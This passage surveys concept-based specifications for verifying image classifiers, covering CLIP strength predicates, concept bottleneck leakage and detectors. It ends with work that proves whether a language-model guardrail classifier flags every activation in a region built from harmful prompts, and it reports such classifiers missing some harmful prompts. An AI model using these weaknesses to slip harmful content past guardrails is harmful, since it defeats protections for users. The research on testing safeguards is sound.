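A map called rep assigns each concept a function that scores how strongly the concept is present in an image. The predicate con1 > con2 is true of an image x if rep(con1)(x) > rep(con2)(x). The language allows any such scoring functions, so a network can satisfy a specification under one choice of rep and violate it under another.

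Every statement about a concept is a comparison, so some formulas mean less than their wording suggests. An image with neither wheels nor ears can satisfy wheels > ears, and "not hasCon(ears)" is true whenever another concept on the list scores as high as ears, even if the image shows ears.

### From captions to a linear probe

To find the direction for a concept, Mangal and colleagues insert its name into about 70 templates, giving captions such as "a photo containing a metallic object". Some templates don't work well with adjectives and produce captions like "a photo of my metallic". The researchers then run CLIP's text encoder on the captions and average the resulting vectors to get q. For CLIP itself, the concept's score on x is the cosine similarity between q and CLIP's vector for x.

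The main subject of the study is a separate image classifier, ResNet18, whose activations live in a different space. One could still score each image with CLIP's image encoder, but then the verifier would have to analyse that encoder too. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, had found that an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) translates one vision model's activations into another's surprisingly well. Mangal and colleagues fit such a map, M·w + d, where w is a ResNet18 activation. They choose M and d to minimize the average squared distance between M·enc(x) + d and CLIP's vector for x over the training images. The score of a concept becomes

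rep(con)(x) = cos(M·enc(x) + d, q).

This score depends on the image only through ResNet18's activation, so the group's theorem about encoder and head applies, and the verifier only has to analyse the head. The theorem holds because each basic statement has the same truth value for x as for enc(x), and combining statements with "and", "or" and "not" preserves this. The verification does not use CLIP's image encoder.

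To check predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears, a solver looks for an activation w that the head labels "truck" and on which ears beat wheels. The head computes the ten class scores as A·w + b, and q̂ stands for q scaled to length 1. The solver maximizes ε under these constraints:

1. l_i ≤ w_i ≤ u_i for each of the 512 entries (w lies in a box).
2. A_truck·w + b_truck ≥ A_k·w + b_k for each of the nine other classes k (the label is "truck").
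3. z = M·w + d (z is the translated activation).
4. z·q̂_ears ≥ z·q̂_wheels + ε (ears beat wheels by at least ε).

If ε cannot be positive, the specification holds on the whole box, apart from ties. Cosine similarity isn't linear, because it divides by |z|, but |z| divides both sides of constraint 4 and cancels. All the constraints are therefore linear, and the solver takes at most a few seconds. A condition on a single concept, such as "the similarity to wheels is at least 0.3", would not be linear. After the cancellation, ε is |z| times the gap between two cosine similarities, so it has no fixed scale.

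Substituting constraint 3 into constraint 4 shows what kind of predicate this is. Wheels > ears holds exactly when

p(w) = (q̂_wheels − q̂_ears)·(M·w + d)

is positive. So the strength predicate is a linear probe on ResNet18's activations, with weights that come from captions and a fitted map instead of labelled examples of wheels and ears.

### What the solver found

The images come from RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes. Humans labeled the photographs for attributes, and the study uses 18 of these attributes. Mangal and colleagues call an attribute relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images have it. Trucks have six relevant attributes (wheels, text, metallic, rectangular, long and tall) and twelve irrelevant ones. Pairing each relevant attribute with each irrelevant one gives 72 predicates for trucks and 522 across all ten classes. ResNet18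 classifies 96.73% of the test images correctly. The fitted map has an R² of 0.786 on the test images, so it does not explain about a fifth of the variance in CLIP's image vectors.

The group attempted proofs only for predicates that held on the training set with a probability above 95%. They drew the boxes from recorded activations, as Cheng and colleagues had, but with three different choices of images:

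- all images that ResNet18 assigns to the class
- only the images that it assigns to the class correctly
- smaller groups of images that share a mined neuron pattern, which gave 11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars

For trucks, the predicate rectangular > patterned had the smallest violation ε, while wheels > colored-eyes had a large one. The pattern boxes had lower violations overall. Restricting the box to correctly classified images reduced the violation of every specification, which Mangal and colleagues had expected because correct predictions should rest on better reasons. But the box for correctly classified images lies inside the box for all images of the class, so its largest violation cannot be higher, and the same reduction would appear even if correctness had nothing to do with it.

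They also take a small ε as a sign that the predicate is likely to hold when the network predicts "truck". However, ε describes only the worst point in the box, not how common violations are. Since the predicates held on nearly all training images, the worst points may well be combinations of values that no photograph produces.

In two of the truck boxes and one of the car boxes, the violation was zero for every specification. Each of these boxes contained a single input, with equal lower and upper bounds, so the proof only evaluates the predicates on one photograph. The other pattern boxes satisfied some specifications and violated others. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions, as in local robustness proofs, and say that the violations often come from noise in the boxes.

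They also verified CLIP itself as a classifier, which requires no affine map. Here each box extended 0.25, 1 or 2 standard deviations to either side of the class average in every entry. The solver found a counterexample in every case, even in the smallest boxes. To support this choice of region, they generated pictures from the average activation for cars. The pictures look roughly like cars, but they concern only the centre of the box. If the 512 entries were independent and normally distributed, even the largest box would contain only about one image in 20 billion. Correlations between the entries make the true share larger, but the boxes probably still leave out many real images.

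Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, avoid boxes by proving statements along a curve. They take the vector of one image and two captions, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". The caption vectors span a plane with perpendicular unit vectors e1 and e2. The image vector splits into a part in this plane, of length r, and a remainder z⊥. Rotating the part in the plane by an angle φ gives the curve

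z(φ) = r(cos φ·e1 + sin φ·e2) + z⊥.

Along the curve, the difference between two class scores has the form a·cos φ + b·sin φ + c, so a formula gives the exact angles at which the label changes. On a scale from 0 to 1, one picture of a gyoza is labeled a gyoza up to 0.77 and a samosa after that. The certificate is exact for the curve, but real pictures of increasingly triangular gyoza may not lie on it. Yang and colleagues assume that similarity to a concept's vector measures how strongly the concept is present.

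### Testing the concept link

Mangal and colleagues validate rep statistically because their proofs are sound only relative to it. They say they would not attempt to verify a concept that CLIP represents badly, and they expect larger vision-language models to provide better maps.

The validation measured how often the test images of each class satisfy the predicates expected for that class. The rates for trucks were consistently high, except on predicates involving "text". Results were similar for the other classes and for ResNet18's activations after translation into CLIP's space.

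This test is partly circular because it starts from predicates expected to hold and counts their holding as evidence for rep. Suppose rep only recognized trucks and gave every truck a high score for wheels. Then wheels > ears would hold for all trucks, including those whose wheels are out of view, and rep would pass. A failure is also hard to interpret, since the error may be in either rep or the network. The 95% filter removes the predicate in both cases, so it may remove specifications that would have exposed a fault in the network.

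Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, use the same models and data and conclude that ResNet18 struggles to identify text. But predicates about "text" also do badly with CLIP alone, so the problem may lie in CLIP's direction for "text". Moayeri and colleagues found that CLIP was also weak at recognizing digits.

A better test compares images of the same class with and without the concept, which RIVAL10's labels would have allowed. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, ran such a test on three other sets of labelled images. The average CLIP scores for the concept were:

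| Images | Concept present | Same class, concept absent | Other class, concept absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monuments | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 |
| Birds | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 |
| ImageNet objects | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 |

In 40% to 50% of the comparisons, the group of images without the concept had the higher score. So CLIP's score depends mostly on which concepts usually go with the class, and very little on whether the image shows them. *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (2025) likewise reports that CLIP relies more on the overall class label than on details such as "fluffy tails". This kind of error is dangerous for a specification like predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears, because a falsely high score for wheels lets the specification hold on an image without wheels.

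Moayeri and colleagues compared translated activations with human labels, using a larger network, ResNet-50, and 28 RIVAL10 attributes. They report an AUROC of 0.8, meaning an image with the attribute scores higher than one without it about 80% of the time. This is evidence that the directions track the attributes, but the comparison includes images of different classes, so recognizing the class may account for much of the score.

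### Concepts in the image and concepts in the network

In one example from the study, ResNet18 labels a photograph of a plane as a ship. CLIP labels the photograph correctly, but it answers "ship" when given ResNet18's translated activation instead. Mangal and colleagues present this as evidence that the map does not align the two spaces faithfully. In a similar case, ResNet18 labels a ship as a frog, and CLIP does the same when given the translated activation.

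Whether this is a defect depends on what "wings" is supposed to mean. If it means that the photograph shows wings, the translated activation is misleading. If it means that ResNet18 represents wings internally, the translation may be accurate, because ResNet18 did treat the plane as a ship. We need the second meaning to check whether a network predicts "truck" for the right reasons. But with that meaning, the specification offers little protection against encoder errors, because one faulty activation can produce both the wrong label and the concepts that match it.

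Hu and colleagues observed this in adversarial images. They slightly altered every RIVAL10 test image so that ResNet18 misclassified it, then examined the images that the network now labelled "truck". None of these images showed a truck, but most of the predicates relevant to trucks held for them. A specification that requires those predicates would therefore hold on such images and not reveal the mistake.

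### Debugging and runtime checks

Hu and colleagues, who include most of the original team, use the predicates for statistics rather than proofs. To debug ResNet18, they treat CLIP as the reference. ResNet18 misclassified 163 test images, and CLIP classified 145 of them correctly. For each of those 145, they attribute the mistake to ResNet18's encoder if CLIP's label changes when CLIP receives ResNet18's translated activation, and to ResNet18's head otherwise. They found 61 encoder errors and 84 head errors.

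They tested the method by damaging known parts of the network. When they put random weights throughout the encoder, the method attributed 4,271 errors to the encoder and 405 to the head. With random weights in the head, it attributed 101 to the encoder and 4,571 to the head. But when they damaged only one block inside the encoder, it attributed 3,064 errors to the head and only 1,183 to the encoder.

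At runtime, they record which of the 324 possible comparisons between concepts hold for a new image and check whether the result looks more like those from past correct or incorrect classifications. The paper's introduction gives a detection accuracy of about 80% for both misclassified and adversarial images. The detailed results are much weaker for misclassifications, of which the check detected only 16.3% overall. The rates for individual classes range from 50% to 100%, so the overall figure can't be their average. Those rates are also based on only about four images per class, because the test used a quarter of the 163 errors. The check detected 67.8% of one common type of adversarial image and raised false alarms on 20.8% of unaltered images.

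Hu and colleagues note that their reference model, a version of CLIP, was only 14.8% accurate under changes in brightness, which any outdoor camera will encounter.

Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2025), in *Fighting AI with AI*, propose using CLIP inside a monitor for an experimental NASA rover. The rule is that once the rover is on a path, it must eventually reach a traffic cone. Software translates the rule into an automaton that reads two predicates from each camera image, "on path" and "cone encountered". A predicate counts as true if the similarity between the image and the predicate's caption exceeds 0.4. The paper illustrates the idea with one sequence of images and gives no error rates. Using the same threshold for all concepts looks risky because, in the table above, ImageNet pictures without the concept score higher on average than bird pictures with it.

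Labelled data can give such monitors a statistical guarantee. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) uses conformal calibration, which measures prediction errors on held-out examples and derives a margin that future errors will exceed only with a chosen probability. One calibration covers a family of formulas, and the method works with any image encoder. The guarantee assumes that future images resemble the calibration data.

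### Shapes, relations and negation

CLIP works much less well for some concepts than for others. In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025) argue that its directions may be too imprecise to distinguish things that look alike, such as a circle and an octagon, and propose training concept detectors from labels instead.

Measurements support the worry about shapes. Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering*, drew 13,244 simple images, each with three coloured shapes, and searched for them using captions that list the shapes. CLIP ranked the right image first at most 3.5% of the time, and typically confused pentagons with hexagons and stars with triangles. It matched images of a single shape perfectly, so the errors come from packing several objects into one vector, and traffic scenes nearly always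 contain several objects.

Prakash and colleagues also tried to correct the mismatch with a linear map from text vectors to image vectors. The map reduced the distance between them by 85%, but a measure of how differently the two sets are arranged barely changed, from 0.00580 to 0.00578. A good fit therefore doesn't guarantee that concepts keep their positions relative to one another. Strength predicates depend on those positions, which is a reason for caution about the R² of 0.786.

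CLIP's text encoder also loses much of a caption's information about spatial relations. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) found that, for single sentences, the encoder's output kept 98% of the signal for colour but only 52% of the signal for spatial relations. A caption such as "a car to the left of the lane" may therefore give a direction that represents the car much better than its position.

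CLIP-type models handle negation even worse. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025), their best result was 39% on four-choice questions with some negated answers, where guessing gives 25%. A likely cause is that few training captions contain a negation. *Not Just What's There* (2026) puts the share at 0.7% or less. Con_spec largely avoids the problem by keeping "not" outside the caption. But Mangal and colleagues also suggest moving logical connectives into captions to simplify formulas, which would be a mistake for "not". Steering may help. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) found a direction for negation in CLIP's space and used it to improve how the model responds to negation.

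There is little evidence that larger models will fix rep for these concepts, as Mangal and colleagues hope. The negation study found newer models no better than CLIP, and widening CLIP's text encoder from 512 to 768 numbers did not improve its handling of spatial relations.

Sometimes the image vector contains the information, but a caption fails to pick it out. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports this problem with matching attributes to objects, such as identifying which of two shapes is red. In such cases, a probe trained on labelled images could succeed where a caption fails. Even a trained probe may not be enough for fine shape. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a network trained to extract shape from CLIP's vectors. It performed worse than a network trained directly for shape matching,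 and the paper attributes the gap to information missing from the vectors.

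## Concept bottlenecks and concept detectors trained from labels

A detector trained on labelled images can pick up concepts that a caption misses, but someone has to supply the labels. Developers can use these labels while training the network, so that the concepts become part of it, or later, to attach detectors to a finished network.

### A network built around named scores

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, train networks to represent chosen concepts in one layer. A concept bottleneck model turns the input into a list of named scores, such as "bone spur" or "black wings", and computes the final label from those scores alone. The bottleneck activation has one entry per concept, so the function p for a concept reads that entry. Most networks are easy to convert. The developer resizes one layer to one neuron per concept and adds a training penalty for scores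 that differ from the concept labels.

Koh and colleagues tested this on knee X-rays and on CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 labelled attributes. Their best bottleneck model misclassified 19.9% of the test photographs of birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network, and its concept scores were wrong about 3% of the time. The part after the bottleneck is a single linear layer, so a verifier can check a rule about attributes and species almost instantly.

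The 3% needs careful interpretation because the labels were assigned by species. The original attribute labels were noisy, so the researchers took a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings". A score can therefore match the labels by depending on the species, even when the wings are out of view.

### Checking a stop-sign rule by hand

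Dankworth and Schwalbe use the rule "red and octagonal implies stop sign" as an example. Suppose a bottleneck has three scores between 0 and 1: r for red, o for octagonal and b for a white horizontal bar, which no-entry signs have. A linear final layer computes two class scores:

- stop sign: r + 4·o
- no entry: 2·r + 4·b

The label is "stop sign" when the margin 4·o − r − 4·b is positive. A concept counts as present when its score is at least 0.5.

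A linear function on a box is lowest at a corner, and the signs of the weights determine which one. Here the margin is lowest at o = 0.5, r = 1 and b = 1, where it is 2 − 1 − 4 = −3. So the rule is false, and the counterexample is a red octagon with a white bar. No such road sign exists, so the developer might add the condition b ≤ 0.2. The lowest margin is then 2 − 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the rule holds.

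The region is much less of a problem here than in the driving network. If every score lies between 0 and 1 by construction, the unit cube contains every possible combination of scores, and the proof needs no runtime monitor. However, the best bird model passes unbounded scores to its final layer, and when Koh and colleagues squashed them into the range from 0 to 1, the error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

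### How label information gets into the scores

Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train a concept bottleneck model. In independent training, the final part learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, the encoder learns the concepts first, and the final part then learns from the encoder's scores. In joint training, both parts learn together, and a weight λ sets how much concept errors count relative to errors in the final prediction.

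Joint training rewards the encoder for putting any information that helps predict the label into the concept scores. Suppose the developers of the sign classifier leave the white bar out of the list of concepts. The encoder can give red signs a red score of 0.6 if they have no bar and 1 if they have one. Both scores are above 0.5, so the red score is correct every time, but the final layer can also use it to detect the bar.

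This is called leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as the information that the scores ĉ add about the label y once the true concepts c are known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where H is the uncertainty that remains about y. If the true concepts settle the label completely, this is zero. The scores can still carry information about one another, and a single score can still reveal more about the label than its own concept does.

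Koh and colleagues had already seen a symptom of this problem in an X-ray model trained jointly with a small λ. Its predictions got slightly worse when they replaced its concept scores with the true values.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage doesn't require joint training. They took handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained an encoder on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Neither concept was present in any image, so the true labels couldn't help distinguish odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network, trained afterwards on only the encoder's two concept scores, distinguished them with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Such a score depends on how far an image lies from the concept's boundary, so it carries information about the image even when the concept is absent.

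Their other main experiment left out a concept that the label depends on. The label was positive if at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts were present, but the bottleneck had scores for only two of them. A classifier given the true values of those two concepts reached an AUROC of 0.875, the highest possible from those values alone. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999. Each of its two scores also predicted the missing concept, with an AUROC of about 0.75. Adding an unnamed third score didn't solve the problem, because that score did not reliably take over the missing concept.

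In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) used a label that is positive if either of two concepts is present. At λ = 0.01, the distribution of the first concept's scores looked more like the label's than the concept's. They list weak concept training among the main causes of leakage, along with missing concepts, overly expressive scores and a final part that cannot represent the true rule.

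### What leakage does to a proved rule

Leakage alone cannot make a proved rule false. If the red score is at least 0.5 exactly when the sign is red, the concept link holds, and a proof for all scores from 0.5 to 1 is valid regardless of what else those scores encode. The proof may be harder to obtain, because the final layer's output depends on differences within that range.

The larger danger is that the scores tend to be wrong on the same images that the network gets wrong. Suppose the octagon score partly tracks the label, so that it falls whenever the image gives the network little evidence of a stop sign. If the network fails to recognize a stop sign, the octagon score is likely to be below its threshold. The rule does not apply to that image, so the proof remains valid even though the car drives through the stop sign. The bound from the driving network still holds, but with leakage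 a large share of the misses may be violations.

Leakage also weakens rules of the form "output implies concept". If the octagon score is partly a copy of the label, a proof that every "stop sign" label comes with a high octagon score gives little evidence about why the network chose that label.

### Remedies and measurements

An obvious remedy for leakage is to round each score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the final part. Parisini and colleagues regard such models as free of leakage by definition if the two parts are also trained independently. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captures a surprising amount of information about handwritten digits. For unrounded scores, *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that if vectors with d entries separate the classes linearly, a number of random concept directions on the order of d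 is very probably enough to separate them too. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the named concepts help the model classify. The paper proposes arranging the concepts in a tree of m smaller decisions, so that about m times as many random concepts are needed for the same effect.

Another remedy is to penalize leakage during training. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that such a penalty, combined with a change to the model's architecture, reduced the average concept error from 0.220 to 0.107, but reduced leakage about the label only from 0.208 to 0.145.

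All of this depends on measuring leakage well. Parisini and colleagues propose two measures. The first is how much more each predicted concept reveals about the label than its true value does, and the second is how much more predicted concepts reveal about each other than their true values do. They find that these measures predict well how a model responds when someone corrects its concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) instead takes the concepts least correlated with the label and checks whether their learned scores predict the label better than their true values do.

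A low leakage score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured label leakage in four kinds of concept model, with one training run each. An ordinary bottleneck scored 0.0523, two models with richer concept representations scored 0.0982 and 0.1084, and the fourth scored only 0.0017. The fourth model predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so training it to predict labels doesn't push extra label information into the concepts. For the same reason, a proof about its concept scores would not establish anything about the labels it predicts.

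Some researchers doubt that leakage should be removed. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage has to be inaccurate. With only 22 bird attributes, an independently trained bottleneck, which has no leakage, classified 47.61% of photographs correctly. A model with 500 extra unnamed activations, trained with an intervention loss, reached 73.31% with nearly the same concept accuracy. This loss penalizes label errors made after the true concepts replace the predicted ones. Of the five activations with the largest weights for a species, the two models shared 4.31 on average, negligibly fewer than the 4.45 shared by two training runs of the independent bottleneck. Without the intervention loss, the overlap between the two models fell to 2.01.

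This is good evidence that such a model uses its named concepts, but the model is much harder to verify. The final layer has 522 inputs, and 500 of them are unnamed. A proof of "red and octagonal implies stop sign" must hold for every value those 500 can take, and a few large weights among them could make the claim false. The developer would again need to limit the inputs to a region drawn from data, which might omit some possible values.

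Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the unnamed activations contain all the label information that the concepts lack, and the information about each concept is in that concept's own score. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove that these two conditions don't make it safe to correct a concept. They construct cases in which the second condition holds exactly and the first as closely as one likes, yet replacing a wrong score with the true value increases the expected error by an arbitrarily large amount. The correction changes the named score but not the unnamed activations, and the final part can handle the new combination badly. They add a training penalty for every case in which correcting one more concept increases the error. Together with the intervention loss, the penalty substantially reduced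 the harm.

### Detectors attached to a finished network

Most deployed networks have no bottleneck, and developers may not know during training which concepts a later rule will involve. They can still train a detector on the activations of the finished network. When Koh and colleagues compared the two approaches on the birds, linear probes on an ordinary network got 9.3% of the attributes wrong, against 3.4% for an independently trained bottleneck. The bottleneck was also more accurate on the X-rays, where the labels describe individual images, so the voting within species cannot explain its whole advantage.

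In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) explain why a linear detector can fail even if the network represents the concept well. Suppose the activations of tigers, lions, zebras and cows form four clusters at the corners of a square, with the two striped animals at opposite corners. A straight line can cut off any one corner, so the final layer can still separate the four classes, but no straight line separates the striped animals from the other two. They instead use a detector with a curved boundary, which describes such concepts more accurately but gives a verifier a harder constraint than a linear inequality.

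Dankworth and Schwalbe also use linear detectors but attach them at several layers, because simple visual concepts may be easier to detect in early layers than in later ones. They criticize the CLIP-based specifications for using a single layer. They also note that the characterizer for the driving network is close to the output and does not split the condition into simpler concepts. Proving a property with early detectors would require analysing more layers.

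To avoid the work of proving that a rule has no violations, Dankworth and Schwalbe search for violations instead. Each detector and each class gives a number between 0 and 1, and fuzzy logic combines these numbers into a degree of truth for the rule. In one version, "a and b" is the product a·b and "not a" is 1 − a. If red is 0.9, octagonal is 0.8 and stop sign is 0.1, the rule "red and octagonal implies stop sign" has the value 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.352. A gradient-based attack then changes the image slightly until the value is low enough to count as false.

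Every violation found this way is an actual array of pixels, so we know that some input produces the activation. The attack can also find errors that an ordinary attack would miss. For the rule "not octagonal implies not a stop sign", it may find an image that the network still correctly labels as a stop sign but in which the octagon detector no longer responds. However, an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that no violation exists.

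A violation may occur because the network broke the rule or because a detector responded to a concept that isn't there. Dankworth and Schwalbe expect the detectors to be easier to fool, in which case many violations would reveal more about the detectors than about the network's logic. They hope to retrain networks on the violations, but warn that this could ruin the detectors, because they were fitted to the old activations. Their position paper includes no experiments, so how often each cause occurs is still unknown.

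### A separate network as the predicate

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, don't read the concept from the network under test at all. They train a second network g, which they call a specification network, to recognize stop signs. The specification for the driving network f is then:

for every image x, if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

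The verifier translates both networks into constraints on the same image x and searches for an x that breaks the rule. Xie and colleagues built their tool on Marabou, an existing verifier, with few changes. They advise training g on different data than f, and preferably with a different architecture, so that the two don't make the same systematic errors. They also suggest that regulators could supply specification networks as a common reference.

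This independence is the main advantage over a detector on f's own activations, which shares the errors of f's encoder. Dankworth and Schwalbe object to the extra training that the second network requires. The verifier also has to handle two complete networks, starting from the pixels.

The experiments were therefore small. For traffic signs, the images had 16 × 16 pixels, f had three hidden layers of 12 neurons, and g had three hidden layers of 5. One property required f to output a class whenever g detects that class, for every possible image. The tool proved this for all the traffic-sign networks. For handwritten digits, it found a counterexample in every case except one, where it ran out of time.

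Xie and colleagues suspect that the low resolution explains the success on traffic signs. Alternatively, some of the specification networks may rarely or never output "yes", which would make the rule trivially true. This is hard to tell because the paper doesn't report their accuracy. The counterexamples are also ambiguous, since they show only that f and g disagree.

A learned predicate can also define the region of inputs that a specification covers. Xie and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that reproduces its input, and limited another specification to images that the autoencoder reproduces well. The counterexamples for handwritten digits were mostly random noise without this limit, and the examples they show with it look much more like digits. A proof under this limit covers every realistic image only if the autoencoder reproduces all of them well.

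### Turning words into pixel regions

Elboher and colleagues define the specification on the input, but it still depends on a learned detector. Given a photograph and a request such as "the bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded", a language model extracts the object ("beak") and the operation ("occlude"). An object detector that accepts text descriptions then draws a box around the beak. The specification requires the label to stay the same for every permitted change to the pixels inside the box. This is an ordinary robustness query that existing verifiers can handle.

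The language models identified the object and the operation correctly in 85% to 100% of cases. The detector did much worse on the bird photographs. It found the right region 55% of the time with permissive confidence thresholds, and 23% or 38% of the time with strict ones, depending on how much detail the description contained. At least one of the four settings succeeded in 83% of cases, but achieving that accuracy would require knowing which setting to use in each case.

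The user must approve the detected region before the program builds the specification. If the user refuses, the program returns "unknown" without calling the verifier. This prevents a wrong box from leading to a valid proof about the wrong pixels. At the best single setting, a careful user would reject almost half of the boxes. The published procedure stops after a rejection, but offering the user boxes from the other settings could presumably let many of these requests proceed.

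Approval is practical because each specification concerns one photograph and one visible box. Nobody can inspect a set of activations this way, so a rule over such a set has to rely on its detectors' measured error rates. As with activation regions, a box that is too large is safe. But a user could easily miss that a box cuts off the tip of the beak and approve it, and the proof would then not cover an occlusion of the whole beak.

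## A region of harmful activations in a language-model guardrail

People can phrase a harmful request in countless ways, so with text there is no box on the input for a user to approve. Companies that run language models often protect them with a guardrail classifier, a separate model that scores each exchange for harm and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. They test these classifiers by red-teaming, in which people or programs attack them. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) object that red-teaming rules out only the attacks that someone tried, so they try to prove that a classifier flags every activation in a region that represents harmful prompts.

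### Why a small ball around a word means little

A language model first replaces each token with a vector, its embedding. A verifier could check a small ball around each embedding, as it does around a photograph. *The King is Naked* (La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, 2021) explains why this works badly for text. The vocabulary is finite, so almost no vector in the ball belongs to a word, but a violation at any of them makes the proof fail. Embeddings also tend to place words that occur in similar contexts close together, so "good" and "bad" can fall in the same ball, although a classifier of film reviews should treat them differently. Finally, a ball covers only word-for-word replacements, so it may contain "the film was nice" as a variant of "the movie was good", but not "an enjoyable thriller".

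### Enclosing known harmful prompts

Kezins and colleagues define the region at the other end of the network, just before the output. The encoder is a whole transformer, which turns the exchange into one activation h. The head is a weighted sum followed by the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The team runs known harmful prompts through the encoder and encloses their activations in a convex region R, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The specification is:

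for every h in R, σ(w·h + b) > τ.

This example has no probe, because a prompt is treated as harmful if its activation lies in R. In the driving network, the region was supposed to contain all activations, and the characterizer picked out the roads that bend right. Here R serves both purposes, so an error in its shape is also an error in the link between activations and the concept of harm.

If R is a box, the worst point has a simple formula. The derivative of the sigmoid is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is always positive, so the score is lowest where z = w·h + b is lowest. As in the stop-sign example, the signs of the weights determine the worst corner. Each term w_i·h_i varies independently of the others, and it is lowest at the entry's lower bound l_i if the weight is positive and at its upper bound u_i if it is negative. Hence

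z_min = Σ min(w_i·l_i, w_i·u_i) + b.

If σ(z_min) is above τ, the classifier flags every point in the box. Otherwise, the corner that gives z_min is a counterexample. This check is exact and takes one pass through the entries, however large the encoder is.

The team first rotates the box to line up with the directions in which the activations vary most, so it fits them more tightly. They adapted this step from earlier work on sentence embeddings. Rotating the weights in the same way leaves every score unchanged, so the formula still applies.

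### The shape decides the verdict

Suppose the classifier head computes z = 2·h1 − h2 and flags a prompt when z is positive. Two harmful prompts have the activations (h1, h2) = (0.2, 0) and (1, 0.9). Their values of z are 0.4 and 1.1, so it flags both.

The smallest upright box around them has h1 from 0.2 to 1 and h2 from 0 to 0.9. The weight of h1 is positive and that of h2 is negative, so z is lowest at the corner (0.2, 0.9), where it is 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5, and the box fails. With the same classifier and prompts, the line segment between the two prompts passes. Its points are (0.2 + 0.8t, 0.9t) for t from 0 to 1, so z = 0.4 + 0.7t, which is never below 0.4.

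The segment is the convex hull of the two prompts' activations, the smallest convex region that contains them. Every point in a convex hull is a weighted average of the prompts' activations, and its z is the same weighted average of their z values, so its z can't be below the lowest of theirs. The classifier therefore flags the whole hull exactly when it flags every prompt used to build it. Building a hull in hundreds of dimensions is impractical, but this kind of head makes it unnecessary, because running the classifier on the prompts gives the answer. A box is a stricter test only because it has extra corners, which may have nothing to do with harm.

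### Results for BERT, GPT-2 and Llama

Kezins and colleagues trained three guardrail classifiers, starting from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They built the regions from 10,000 harmful exchanges in ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic statements about social groups. They used two thresholds, an optimal one that best balances catching harmful prompts with clearing benign ones, and a pessimistic one set at the lowest score among 100 harmful test prompts, so the classifier catches all of them.

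| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC on test prompts | 0.956 | 0.823 | 0.994 |
| Optimal / pessimistic threshold | 0.48 / 0.13 | 0.37 / 0.15 | 0.80 / 0.80 |
| Harmful test prompts flagged at the optimal threshold | 86% | 85% | 100% |
| Lowest score among the 10,000 harmful prompts | 0.070 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| One box | violated | violated | violated |
| Several boxes | violated | violated | violated |
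| Gaussian coverage, optimal / pessimistic threshold | 55% / 100% | 90% / 98% | 80% / 80% |

The single box contained a violation for every classifier at both thresholds. The version with several boxes uses a clustering algorithm to group similar activations and gives each group its own box. It also failed in every case, but the paper reports only one verdict per classifier and threshold, not how many boxes failed.

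Ordinary testing would have reached the single-box verdict without a proof, because each classifier gave at least one of the 10,000 prompts a score far below both thresholds, and that prompt's activation is in the box. Kezins and colleagues present these low scores as confirmation that the violations are not artefacts of the box's shape, and the scores do confirm the verdict. One of their examples is a list of insults about women, which is clearly harmful. The paper doesn't report how many of the 10,000 prompts each classifier missed. That count would be more informative than the verdict, since a single miss is enough to fail the box.

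The pessimistic threshold's failure is not surprising, because a threshold that catches 100 out of 100 harmful prompts in a sample could still miss about 3% of harmful prompts in general, or 300 in 10,000.

When there are several boxes, the missed prompts may lie outside all of them, because the clustering algorithm can leave outliers ungrouped. In that case, the violations could be in empty corners of the boxes. The paper doesn't report whether the missed prompts are inside or outside the boxes.

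### What the boxes contain

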